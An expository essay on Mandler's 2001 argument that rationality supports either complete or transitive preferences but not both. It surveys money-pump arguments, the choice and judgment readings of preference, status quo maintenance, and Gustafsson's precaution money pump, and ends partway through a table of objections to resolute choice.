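# Mandler's argument that rationality supports complete or transitive preferences, but not both

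## Completeness, transitivity and the meaning of preference before 2001

Economists and decision theorists usually assume that a rational agent has complete preferences (it can rank any two options) and transitive ones (if it ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z). The economist Michael Mandler argued in *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) that the usual defences of these two conditions rely on different meanings of "preference". Rationality supports completeness but not transitivity if preference means what an agent chooses, and transitivity but not completeness if it means the agent's judgment of what leaves it better off.

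For decades before Mandler wrote, economists had disagreed about whether to understand preference as choice or as judgment. Understanding the disagreement requires a few definitions and one famous argument.

### The two axioms

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when it ranks x at least as high as y. Other preference relations can be defined from it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Mandler also starts from weak preference, according to Yasgur's doctoral thesis *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (2011), which quotes Mandler's definitions.

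| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference | The agent weakly prefers x to y, but not y to x | x ≻ y: x ≽ y and not y ≽ x |
| Indifference | The agent weakly prefers each to the other | x ∼ y: x ≽ y and y ≽ x |
| Preferential gap | The agent weakly prefers neither to the other | x ∥ y: neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x |
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other | For all x, y: x ≽ y or y ≽ x |
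| Transitivity | If the agent weakly prefers x to y and y to z, it weakly prefers x to z | For all x, y, z: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
| Acyclicity | No chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point | Never x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ ≻ x₁ |

Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. A transitive agent cannot have a cycle of strict preferences, because transitivity would then imply x₁ ≻ x₁, which is impossible. But an agent can violate transitivity without having a strict cycle. A standard example has 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. The drinker cannot taste a single grain and is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but strictly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. This violates transitivity, which would require indifference between the first and last cups. There is no strict cycle,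 because the series contains only one strict preference.

Completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms in the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The other two axioms are independence (mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change how the agent ranks them) and continuity (if y ranks between x and z, some lottery over x and z is exactly as good as y). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the result, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every lottery L by its expected utility:

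EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o), where p(o) is the probability that L gives outcome o.

The "only if" half is simple to show for completeness and transitivity. Expected utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility has complete preferences. Its preferences are also transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive. An agent that violates either axiom therefore can't be an expected-utility maximizer, whatever u is. Some predictions about advanced AI assume that capable systems will be maximizers of this kind. The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms, so a separate argument is needed for that.

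### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose an agent strictly prefers neither of two options to the other. It may be indifferent or it may have a preferential gap, and its behaviour may look the same in both cases: it has to take something, so perhaps it flips a coin. To tell the cases apart, sweeten one of the options, which means making it slightly better in one respect the agent cares about and changing nothing else. (Souring an option makes it slightly worse in the same way.)

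An agent that wants money and does not care which pot it comes from is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills. If an eleventh bill is added to one pot, the agent strictly prefers that pot. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may also strictly prefer neither. It prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. In that case, the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, because if it were indifferent between them, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg.

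The test relies on the claim that if an agent is indifferent between two options, sweetening one makes the agent prefer it. To prove this, let x⁺ be a sweetened x, so that x⁺ ≻ x, and suppose x ∼ y. Then x⁺ ≽ x ≽ y, and transitivity gives x⁺ ≽ y. If y ≽ x⁺ also held, then x ≽ y ≽ x⁺ would give x ≽ x⁺, which contradicts x⁺ ≻ x. So x⁺ ≻ y. The proof uses transitivity twice. When a dollar fails to break the tie, the agent therefore has either a gap or intransitive preferences, and one can diagnose a gap only by assuming transitivity.

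Some gaps in an agent's preferences exist only because the agent has not thought hard enough, but others look permanent. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in this, because they think rationality constrains the judgments an agent holds but does not require it to hold one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking for something weaker than completeness, which is that the agent could fill in its gaps without violating any of the other requirements.

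### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of offers through which an agent, following its preferences, ends with less than it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of a dean in 1955 with three contracts on his desk:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

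The candidate thinks one step up in rank is worth giving up $500, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. These preferences form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

The candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers C in its place for $20, and the candidate pays. For another $20 the candidate swaps C for B, and for a third $20 swaps B for A. After one round the candidate has paid $60 and holds the original contract, so the dean can start again. If (X, n) means holding contract X after paying n dollars, the candidate has gone from (A, 0) to (C, 20) to (B, 40) to (A, 60), strictly preferring each new position to the one before, although (A, 60) is plainly worse than (A, 0).

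The pump can run forever only if there is some payment that the candidate thinks worth making at every step, however much they have already paid. A single round requires a weaker assumption. In Gustafsson's version, the candidate makes the first two trades for free and pays only for the last, from B to a slightly worse version of A that they still prefer to B, so they end up paying for a contract that was free at the start.

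Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced the example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their version a "cynical department head" extracts $25 at a time from a Mr. S. The name "money pump" dates only from 1965. Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. What Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes explicitly argue concerns a single choice among all three jobs. They hold that a choice is rational only if the agent prefers no other option to the one chosen, and none of the jobs meets that condition for Mr. S. Yasgur points out that this argument does not fit the bribery story, in which Mr. S. faces two jobs at a time and can always take the one he prefers.

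The three-trade money pump also has a well-known weakness. An agent who knows all the offers in advance can see where they lead and refuse an early trade. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the standard pump unconvincing, and constructs others that work against agents with foresight.

Another limit of the money pump matters more for Mandler's question. The pump exploits only a cycle of strict preferences, so at best it supports acyclicity. An agent with x ≻ y ≻ z that does not rank x against z violates transitivity. Starting from z, it will pay to get y and pay again to get x, but it will not pay to return to z because it does not strictly prefer z to x. It also need not think that x, minus the two payments, is worse than the z it started with.

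One can extend the money-pump argument by assuming that an agent will accept any trade to something it ranks at least as high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory presents the pump in this form. The coffee drinker then swaps the unsweetened cup for the next one, and so on up to 999 grains, and finally pays to get the first cup back. Davidson and colleagues had already used such a series of "equal swaps" to defend the transitivity of indifference. But the extended argument still requires that the agent strictly prefer its starting option to its final one. When x ≽ y and y ≽ z hold but x ≽ z does not, only completeness guarantees that z ≻ x. An agent with a preferential gap between x and z escapes the pump. Gustafsson therefore makes his argument for transitivity depend on completeness, which he first defends with separate money pumps against such gaps.

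In 1955 completeness had no such defence. Davidson and colleagues wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and suggested reading the axiom as restricting the theory to options the agent can compare. That is a sensible way to limit a theory, but it gives an agent with incomplete preferences no reason to complete them.

### Choice or judgment

Nineteenth-century economists had explained choice by the pleasure people expected from it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure such pleasure accurately and that economists should make do with rankings, though these were still rankings in someone's mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice alone. A shopper who buys x when y was also within budget reveals a preference for x over y. To extend this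 beyond a single purchase, Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, someone who has revealed a preference for x over y must not also reveal a preference for y over x.

On this definition, completeness requires almost no further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes choice by a function that picks at least one option from every non-empty set, and counts x as at least as good as y if the agent chooses x from some set that contains y. An agent offered only x and y must pick at least one, so no pair is left unranked. If the agent with the egg and the album takes the album, it counts as preferring the album.

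Transitivity does not follow in the same way. An agent can choose x from x and y, y from y and z, and z from x and z. If the agent must also choose from all three together, this pattern violates the weak axiom, because whichever option it picks, it chose another over that option when only those two were available. So on the choice reading, an argument for transitivity has to show why choices should obey the weak axiom.

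Davidson and colleagues had seen part of the difficulty. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each may come from a momentary ranking that is rational. If preferences are nothing more than choices, no series of choices can establish how he ranks more than two options. They thought it more plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions and choices as evidence for them.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) turned this kind of worry into an objection to the whole approach. Yasgur reconstructs it roughly as follows. Suppose a person chooses x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday. If a stable ranking lies behind her choices, at least one of them contradicted it, so there is a reason to accept the weak axiom. Without such a ranking, her choices contradict nothing, and the axiom merely requires her to choose uniformly. Justifying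 the axiom therefore requires the mental states that Samuelson's theory was meant to avoid.

Twenty years later Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that one cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom. Her choices are nevertheless consistent, given that she does not like to take the last piece of fruit.

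A defender of the axiom can reply that "the last apple" and "an apple when there is also an orange" are different options. This makes Erna's choices consistent with the axiom, but only by appealing to what she cares about, which is Sen's point. The same reply is open to a traveller imagined by the philosopher John Broome, whose argument Yasgur sets out. The traveller prefers Rome to the Alps, home to Rome, and the Alps to home. He denies being intransitive because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is the Alps but not when it is Rome, so "home" covers two options. If such redescription is always allowed, transitivity rules out no pattern of actual choices. Broome's remedy was to separate two outcomes only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them, but we cannot tell from a record of choices where that is.

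Sen did not insist on the judgment reading. In 1977 he wrote that he had no strong views on the correct use of "preference", as long as nobody used both senses at once, "attempting an empirical assertion by virtue of two definitions". An economist who defines preference by choice, and then assumes that people think they are better off with what they prefer, seems to have discovered that people always choose what they think is best for themselves. That is a substantive claim about people, and it is often false, because they also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice or loyalty to a commitment.

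## Mandler's argument of 2001

Sen asked economists not to use both senses of "preference" at once. In *A difficult choice in preference theory*, Mandler argues that economists use both at once whenever they say rationality requires preferences to be both complete and transitive. The chapter appeared in *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* (2001), an anthology edited by Elijah Millgram and written mostly by philosophers.

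The argument depends on what counts as a defence of an axiom. In passages that Yasgur quotes, Mandler says that economists do not believe people always choose the best option. They believe that agents who systematically violate the axioms suffer harm, and that with practice and a chance to learn, such agents come to obey them. On this view, an axiom is a requirement of rationality if violating it harms the agent. The theory has no outside standard of what is good for an agent, so "harm" has to mean ending up worse off by the agent's own judgment. By that test, the argument runs as follows:

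1. If preference means choice, forcing secures completeness. Threaten an agent with a third outcome, much worse than x or y, unless it picks one of them, and it will pick.
2. A forced pick expresses no judgment that the chosen option leaves the agent better off than the other one would.
3. If preference means judgment, an agent whose judgments form a cycle can lose money through a series of trades, which supports transitivity. But nothing obliges an agent to reach a judgment about every pair.
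4. Neither defence works on the other reading. Forcing produces choices without producing judgments, and an agent with intransitive choices need not suffer harm.

So rationality does not support both axioms under any single meaning of "preference". Mandler calls this a "curious symmetry" in the flaws of the economists' arguments.

### Forcing a choice

Economists do use the first defence. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that completeness has often been defended with the remark that "people, in the end, make choices". The remark becomes an argument once the agent is forced to choose. *Non-transitivity with no irrationality* (2007), a blog post about Mandler's chapter, gives a version in which the agent gets an electric shock unless it picks one of two goods. The agent will pick one, and if preference means choice, it then has a preference between them.

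On the judgment reading, forcing an agent to choose need not close a preferential gap. Suppose someone threatens to burn both the Fabergé egg and the wedding album unless the agent with a gap between them picks one, and it takes the album. Adding a dollar to the egg would not have made the agent judge it better than the album before the threat, and still would not afterwards, so the gap remains.

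If the agent refuses to pick and loses both, it is harmed. But Yasgur points out that its mistake was to act against its existing judgment that the egg and the album are each better than ashes. The threat gives it a reason to take one of them, but not to rank one above the other.

Defending completeness on the judgment reading requires showing that leaving a pair unjudged is itself irrational, and Mandler sees no reason to think it is. A policy might reduce an agent's comfort and benefit the environment, and the agent may not know how much of one makes up for the other. In *Economics without Preferences* (2025), Mandler argued more generally that a person can hold several conflicting views about a trade-off when the goods do not supply different amounts of the same benefit. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Leonard Savage, Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley alongside Mandler as theorists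 who deny that rationality requires completeness.

### Pumping a chooser

Mandler first considers whether the money pump can support transitivity if preference means choice. On this reading, x ≽ y means that the agent chooses x from x and y, and x ≻ y means that it chooses x and does not choose y. Because the agent is forced to choose, this relation is complete, so every violation of transitivity has the form x ≽ y, y ≽ z and z ≻ x. An agent that starts with z will swap it for y, and then swap y for x. It ends with x, which it never chooses when offered only x and z.

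This is odd, but not yet harmful, because if preferences are only choices, they don't show whether the agent is better off with x or with z. Mandler therefore considers adding a "sliver of psychological content": an agent that strictly prefers a to b judges itself better off with a. With this addition, the agent has traded its way to something it judges worse than what it had, so the pump seems to work on the choice reading too.

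But the agent suffers this harm only if it makes both swaps. To guarantee that it will, we have to read x ≽ y as saying that the agent *always* chooses x from x and y. Mandler thinks this is too demanding when the agent has no judgment about the pair. He uses looser definitions instead:

- x ≽ y: in at least some circumstances, the agent chooses x when y is also available.
- x ≻ y: the agent never chooses y when x is available.

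Forcing an agent to choose still makes its preferences complete, because it will pick at least one option from each pair on some occasion. But y ≽ z no longer implies that an agent holding z will trade it for y.

### The car, the bike and the scooter

In Mandler's counterexample the agent judges z better than x, and has no judgment about y compared with either. *Non-transitivity with no irrationality* turns the three options into a car (x), a bike (y) and a scooter (z), and the agent into a woman who cares about her comfort and about the environment. Some illustrative scores make the example easier to follow:

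| Vehicle | Comfort | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter | 6 | 5 |
| Car | 5 | 3 |
| Bike | 1 | 9 |

The woman has no settled view about how much comfort a given environmental benefit is worth, so she judges one vehicle better than another only if it scores higher on both counts. The scooter scores higher than the car on both. The bike scores 4 points higher than the scooter for the environment but 5 points lower for comfort, and compared with the car it scores 6 points higher and 4 points lower. So she has a gap between the bike and each of the others. Adding the scores would rank all three vehicles, but it would treat a point for comfort as worth exactly a point for the environment, and she has no settled view about that.

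Her judgments are incomplete but transitive. Suppose she also practises status quo maintenance, meaning she keeps what she has unless someone offers her something she judges better. She then makes the following choices.

| She has | Someone offers | She ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter | Bike | Scooter |
| Bike | Scooter | Bike |
| Bike | Car | Bike |
| Car | Bike | Car |
| Scooter | Car | Scooter |
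| Car | Scooter | Scooter |

These choices are complete on Mandler's looser definitions. She sometimes chooses the scooter over the bike and sometimes the reverse, so she weakly prefers each to the other. The same is true of the bike and the car. But she never chooses the car over the scooter. So car ≽ bike and bike ≽ scooter, but scooter ≻ car, which violates transitivity.

None of this harms her. If she starts with the scooter or the bike, she keeps it. If she starts with the car, she refuses the bike, accepts the scooter and then keeps it. She swaps only for something she judges better, and because her judgments are transitive, no series of swaps can leave her with something she judges worse than what she started with. A trader could charge her to swap the car for the scooter, but she would pay only if she judged the scooter better than the car even after the fee.

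A friend has the same judgments but flips a coin whenever she has no judgment about a pair. She starts with the scooter, and might swap it for the bike on one flip and the bike for the car on the next, which would leave her with a vehicle worse than her scooter on both counts. The chance of this is one in four if the trader makes each offer once. If the trader can keep repeating the offers, it will almost certainly happen eventually, and the trader can then sell her the scooter back for a fee.

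On the choice reading, these two women have the same preferences. Each sometimes picks the bike over the scooter or the car and sometimes does the reverse, but neither ever picks the car over the scooter. Only the friend can lose out, so intransitive choices are not enough to cause the harm. The women differ in what each does when she has a gap in her preferences.

Whether her six choices violate transitivity or completeness depends on whether x ≽ y means that she chooses x over y in some circumstances or that she always does. Under the "always" definition, neither the scooter nor the bike is weakly preferred to the other, so her preferences are transitive but incomplete.

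Suppose an agent has a gap between x and y. It judges x⁺, a sweetened version of x, better than x, but has no judgment about how x⁺ compares with y. If the agent practises status quo maintenance, it will sometimes choose x over y and sometimes y over x⁺, but never x over x⁺. On Mandler's looser definitions, every gap of this kind makes the agent's choices intransitive.

Savage's treatment of completeness has the same consequence. According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, he had trouble distinguishing indifference from incompleteness and decided to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete, because two options cannot each be strictly preferred to the other. But it is intransitive when applied to the woman's judgments, because she does not prefer the scooter to the bike or the bike to the car, yet she does prefer the scooter to the car.

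### What status quo bias counts against

Economists call the tendency to stick with what one has "status quo bias". Many economists and others have taken it as strong evidence against the standard economic model of rationality. Mandler agrees that it contradicts the model, but he does not think it makes people irrational, since it need not harm them. *Non-transitivity with no irrationality* quotes his conclusion that "it is the economic account of rationality that must give way".

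This defence covers only some refusals to trade. A woman who keeps her scooter because she has no judgment about how it compares with the bike is no worse off by her own judgment. If she judged the bike better and still kept the scooter, she would be worse off than she could have been, and Mandler's argument would not justify her choice. An observer who sees only that she refused the bike cannot tell which of these is true.

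### What the two defences prove

Yasgur accepts Mandler's main point that the standard defences of the two axioms rely on incompatible readings of "preference". But he thinks Mandler understates the problem in three ways.

Forcing an agent to choose shows that choices occur, and the choice reading then defines those choices as preferences. This does not show that rationality supports completeness on that reading, as Mandler's title implies. Mandler writes that on this reading agents "definitionally satisfy completeness". No agent can then have incomplete preferences or be harmed by them, so rationality has nothing to forbid. Yasgur adds that there are infinitely many possible options, and that it is not irrational to have no preference about options one has never heard of.

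This objection seems right, but it affects only how Mandler states his conclusion. If being forced to choose does not make completeness a requirement of rationality, then rationality supports neither axiom on the choice reading, and there is still no reading on which it supports both.

Yasgur also doubts that the money pump supports transitivity. If any feature of an agent that can lead to harm is irrational, then false beliefs are irrational, because they can lead to harm too. But a person can have a false belief without being irrational. Yasgur thinks that any refinement of the principle that caught intransitive preferences but not false beliefs would be ad hoc. A defender could reply that a person with a false belief about a horse loses money to a bookmaker who knows more about the horse, whereas the trader who runs a money pump needs to know only the agent's preferences, which the agent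 knows too. This difference does not look ad hoc, though the defender would still have to explain why it matters to rationality.

Even if harm is the right test, the money pump supports only acyclicity, so Mandler goes too far when he writes that on the judgment reading rational agents "will satisfy transitivity". Suppose an agent judges x better than y and y better than z, but makes no judgment between x and z. It escapes the pump if it practises status quo maintenance. If it picks arbitrarily, it may swap x for z, pay to get y, pay again to get x, and then repeat the cycle. So the policy that protects an agent with intransitive choices also protects one with intransitive judgments, provided that the judgments contain no strict cycle.

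One could defend full transitivity as part of the meaning of "better". Broome holds that all comparative relations are transitive, and that this is self-evident. But transitivity on the judgment reading would then be true by definition, as completeness is on the choice reading, and the defence would not rely on the money pump.

Finally, Yasgur argues that transitivity may be an empty requirement, citing Broome's traveller, who could deny that his preferences are cyclic by counting "home" as two different options. Mandler does not discuss this problem, which arises on either reading.

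### Yasgur's way out

Yasgur lists three ways to respond to Mandler:

- Change the theory so that it needs only one of the axioms.
- Keep both axioms as idealizations, and admit that nothing justifies them.
- Find a new justification for both.

Mandler sets the first aside because the existing theory has been very successful. He objects that the second describes real people as falling short of an ideal that nobody has justified. He therefore tries the third, and takes a preference to be the judgment an agent reaches after weighing all the reasons it considers relevant.

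On this account, rationality requires transitivity when only one kind of value is at stake. Suppose an agent compares x with y, y with z, and z with x, and assesses each option by the same reasons each time. If it gives those reasons the same role in every comparison, its judgments cannot form a cycle. A cycle therefore means that it treated some reason inconsistently, which Yasgur counts as irrational even if no harm follows.

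Yasgur gives completeness a weaker defence, calling it a "domain assumption", the philosopher Alan Musgrave's term for an assumption that limits where a theory applies. The theory of preference applies where agents have complete preferences, which is most likely when they know what the options are and only one kind of value is at stake. Mandler had also attributed part of the problem to using one theory of preference across very different domains.

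When several kinds of value are at stake, Yasgur thinks that even cyclic preferences can be rational. He imagines Michael, who goes out with friends instead of staying at home because he has not seen them for a long time. He would rather go to the museum than see his friends, because it has a rare display of paintings. And he would rather stay at home than go to the museum, because he cherishes his routine with his family. Yasgur argues that Michael may have chosen the more valuable option each time. He also gives a numerical example, in which three options have different amounts of three kinds of value:

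| Option | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | none | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 10 | none |
| Z | none | 5 | 10 |

Yasgur says that X is more valuable than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. In each comparison, the option he calls more valuable has more of two kinds of value and less of the third. But the cycle appears only if an option with more of most kinds of value is better overall, and he gives no argument for that rule. The woman with the scooter, who judges one option better only if it scores higher on every count, would have a gap between each pair. So the existence of several kinds of value does not by itself show that "better" is intransitive.

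This defence of both axioms on one reading is narrower than it appears. If comfort were all that mattered, the scores would rank the scooter first, the car second and the bike last, and Mandler's counterexample could not arise. With several kinds of value, Yasgur gives up more than Mandler. By Mandler's test, Michael is irrational because he would pay for every move around his cycle and end up where he started. Yasgur cannot fault Michael on that ground, because he has rejected harm as a test of rationality.

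## The argument restated and contested, 2004 to 2025

In later work, Mandler kept harm as the test of rationality, made the test exact, and defended status quo maintenance against economists who explain it differently. Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument against preferential gaps. If it succeeds, rationality supports completeness on the judgment reading too, and Mandler's conclusion is false.

### Outcome rationality

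In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) calls an agent "outcome rational" if its sequence of choices does not lead to a dominated outcome, meaning one it judges worse than another it could have reached. He also renames the two readings psychological preferences, which are an agent's judgments of what leaves it better off, and revealed preferences, which are its choices.

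Mandler concludes that an outcome-rational agent must have transitive psychological preferences, though they may be incomplete. Its revealed preferences are complete, because others can force it to choose. But if its psychological preferences are incomplete, its revealed preferences can be intransitive without harming it.

This standard is stricter than the money pump, which compares only where an agent starts and ends. Suppose an agent judges x better than y and y better than z, but makes no judgment between x and z. It holds z, and a trader offers it x and then y, each once. If it refuses x, its outcome will be dominated, because it will end with either y, which is worse than x, or z, which is worse than y. So it has to take x. By the same reasoning, if it starts with x and the trader offers z and then y, it has to refuse z. To avoid a dominated outcome, then, it must always choose x over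 z, as it would if it judged x better. The money pump gave no such result, and this argument doesn't assume completeness.

Transitive judgments also explain why status quo maintenance is safe when the trader's offers are fixed in advance. Suppose the agent, like the woman with the scooter, ends with an option f that it judges better than anything it gave up on the way. It cannot have refused an option r that it judges better than f, because by transitivity it would also have judged r better than whatever it held at the time, and so would have accepted r.

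Mandler himself holds that status quo maintenance is safe only in simple settings like those of the experiments in which economists have observed it. It can fail when an offer depends on an earlier decision. Suppose an agent has a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It holds the egg, and a trader offers to swap the album for it. Only if the agent accepts will the trader then offer the egg plus a dollar for the album. A status quo maintainer refuses the first swap and keeps the egg, although it could have had the egg and a dollar. To be outcome rational, it would have to take the later offer into account when deciding on the first.

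### One incomplete preference or many complete ones

Behavioural economists usually explain status quo maintenance by assuming that a person's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents. Many claims about preferences then become impossible to test, and nobody can tell whether a decision made the person better or worse off.

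Suppose someone who owns a mug will not sell it for less than $7, but would pay at most $3 for it if she did not own it. On the changing-preference account, she prefers the mug to $5 when she has it and $5 to the mug when she doesn't. If she sells the mug for $5, she is worse off by the preference she had before the sale and better off by the one she has after it. No series of trades could show that her preferences are intransitive, since each trade gives her new ones.

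Mandler instead attributes to the agent a single incomplete preference that never changes. She judges the mug better than any sum below $3 and worse than any sum above $7, but does not rank it against the sums in between. Status quo maintenance then produces both prices. The account is testable, since it predicts that she will never sell the mug for $2 or pay $8 for it. Because her behaviour serves her interests, Mandler sees no reason to expect it to fade with experience.

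Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of *Economics without Preferences*, restates the dilemma by arguing that an agent can have incomplete judgments and make intransitive choices without making itself worse off, so it can violate the axioms however one defines preference. This restatement avoids Yasgur's objection that forcing an agent to choose does not make completeness a requirement of rationality, because Mandler no longer claims that rationality supports completeness on the choice reading. Mandler also defends the endowment effect (people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it) and loss aversion as consequences of rationality.

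Others have taken up the idea. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, uses status quo maintenance to answer philosophers who think "better than" is intransitive, suggesting that some options in their examples are incommensurate. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, separates a theory of preference from a theory of how to implement incomplete preferences. Besides conservative policies such as status quo maintenance, it allows "coherently arbitrary" ones. For instance, an agent might choose arbitrarily once where its preferences are incomplete, then keep its later choices consistent with that one.

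### A disposition to rank

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* is the most developed attempt to defend both axioms on a single reading of "preference", although it does not cite Mandler. For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which can work out the sum of two numbers without having stored it. Completeness therefore does not require an opinion about options one has never heard of, contrary to one of Yasgur's complaints. An agent has a gap only if it would rank neither option at least as high as the other after comparing them.

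This is close to Mandler's judgment reading, since a preference is something in the agent's mind that exists whether or not it ever chooses.

Gustafsson starts with what he calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. An agent holds the egg (A) and has a gap between it and the album (B). The agent also has a gap between the album and a slightly soured A, the egg minus a dollar (A⁻). A trader announces in advance that he will offer the album for the egg and then, if the agent accepts, the egg for the album plus a dollar.

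At the second offer the agent prefers neither option, so it would not be irrational to take the egg minus a dollar. If it does, it has paid a dollar for the egg it started with. But it isn't forced to take this loss, because it may also keep the album, in which case it has only swapped one object for another.

A status quo maintainer refuses the first offer. Gustafsson thinks every rational agent must refuse it, for these reasons:

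1. Making both swaps is an irrational sequence of choices, because the agent could have kept the egg for free.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but its sequence of choices is not, at least one of the choices is irrational. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By decision-tree separability, only the options still reachable bear on what it is rational to choose now. The free egg is gone, and the agent has no preference between what remains.
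4. So if the agent makes both swaps, the first is irrational. But whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

The result is a precaution principle that an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of it and something the agent does not prefer to that soured version. The proof assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do, so even an agent certain that it would keep the album must refuse to swap.

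### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent that follows this principle is safe from the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson uses the same principle to build a pump meant to force the loss. The agent again starts with the egg and knows all four offers in advance. It has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which remains even if a dollar or two is added to or taken from either one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
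|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, minus $1 | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, minus $2 | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, minus $1 | It keeps the egg for free |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4 it has a gap between the album minus a dollar and the egg, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3 it can take the album, or go on to a choice between the album minus a dollar and the egg. The precaution principle requires it to take the album.
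- At offer 2 the choice is therefore between the egg minus $2 and the album. It has a gap between these and might choose either.
- At offer 1 it can take the egg minus $1, or go on to a choice between the egg minus $2 and, in effect, the album. The precaution principle requires it to take the egg minus $1.

So the agent pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept by refusing everything.

A status quo maintainer refuses every offer and keeps the egg without paying. Only agents that obey the precaution principle lose a dollar to the pump. The status quo maintainer has therefore done nothing wrong by Mandler's standard, but by Gustafsson's its refusals of offers 1 and 3 were irrational, regardless of the outcome. Gustafsson claims that agents with gaps can't face these four offers without violating some requirement of rationality, not that they will lose money. The disagreement is therefore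 about whether the requirements are genuine.

Four assumptions support the precaution principle: the four steps above use one each. The argument for completeness adds six more:

- **Backward induction.** The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- **Unexploitability.** An agent that knows the offers in advance does not pay for something it could have kept by refusing them all.
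- **Insensitivity to souring.** A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. Gustafsson treats this as part of what "gap" means.
- **Symmetry.** If a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. The pump needs this because it sours both the egg and the album.
- **Possibility.** Someone could face these offers.
- **Preferential invulnerability.** If preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

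The last assumption makes a gap irrational even for an agent who will never meet such a trader. Economists need not accept that if they defend the axioms by saying that violators suffer harm and learn from it.

Rational Decomposition is also open to dispute. Gustafsson discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with the album above the egg and the other with even the egg minus a dollar above the album. Each swap in the single-souring pump is an improvement by one of the rankings, but the two swaps together leave the agent worse off by both. Perhaps a sequence of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that such a verdict would be useless, because it would never require the agent to do anything differently.

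Decision-tree separability matters most. Without it, rationality could require an agent that has turned down the album to refuse the album minus a dollar. The agent could then safely refuse offer 3, and the pump would fail. A policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down blocks the pump in this way.

### The case against resolute choice

Gustafsson assumes separability until late in the book, where he defends it against resolute choice. A resolute agent follows its plan even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the precaution pump, it could plan to refuse all four offers and then do so. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice. His objections to five of them follow.

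| How the agent stays resolute | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It follows the plan although it prefers not to | Choosing against one's overall preference at the moment of choice is irrational |
| It revises its preferences to fit the plan | If it must drop its original preferences to escape the pump, they were irrational |
| It makes itself unable to depart from the plan | People who adopt plans can still break them, and tying one's hands is an extra option that the trader did not offer |
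| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs among its overall preferences, to which the axioms already apply |
| It counts "keeping to the plan" as part of the outcome | Caring about a past plan for its own sake is irrational, because the lost opportunity is a sunk cost |

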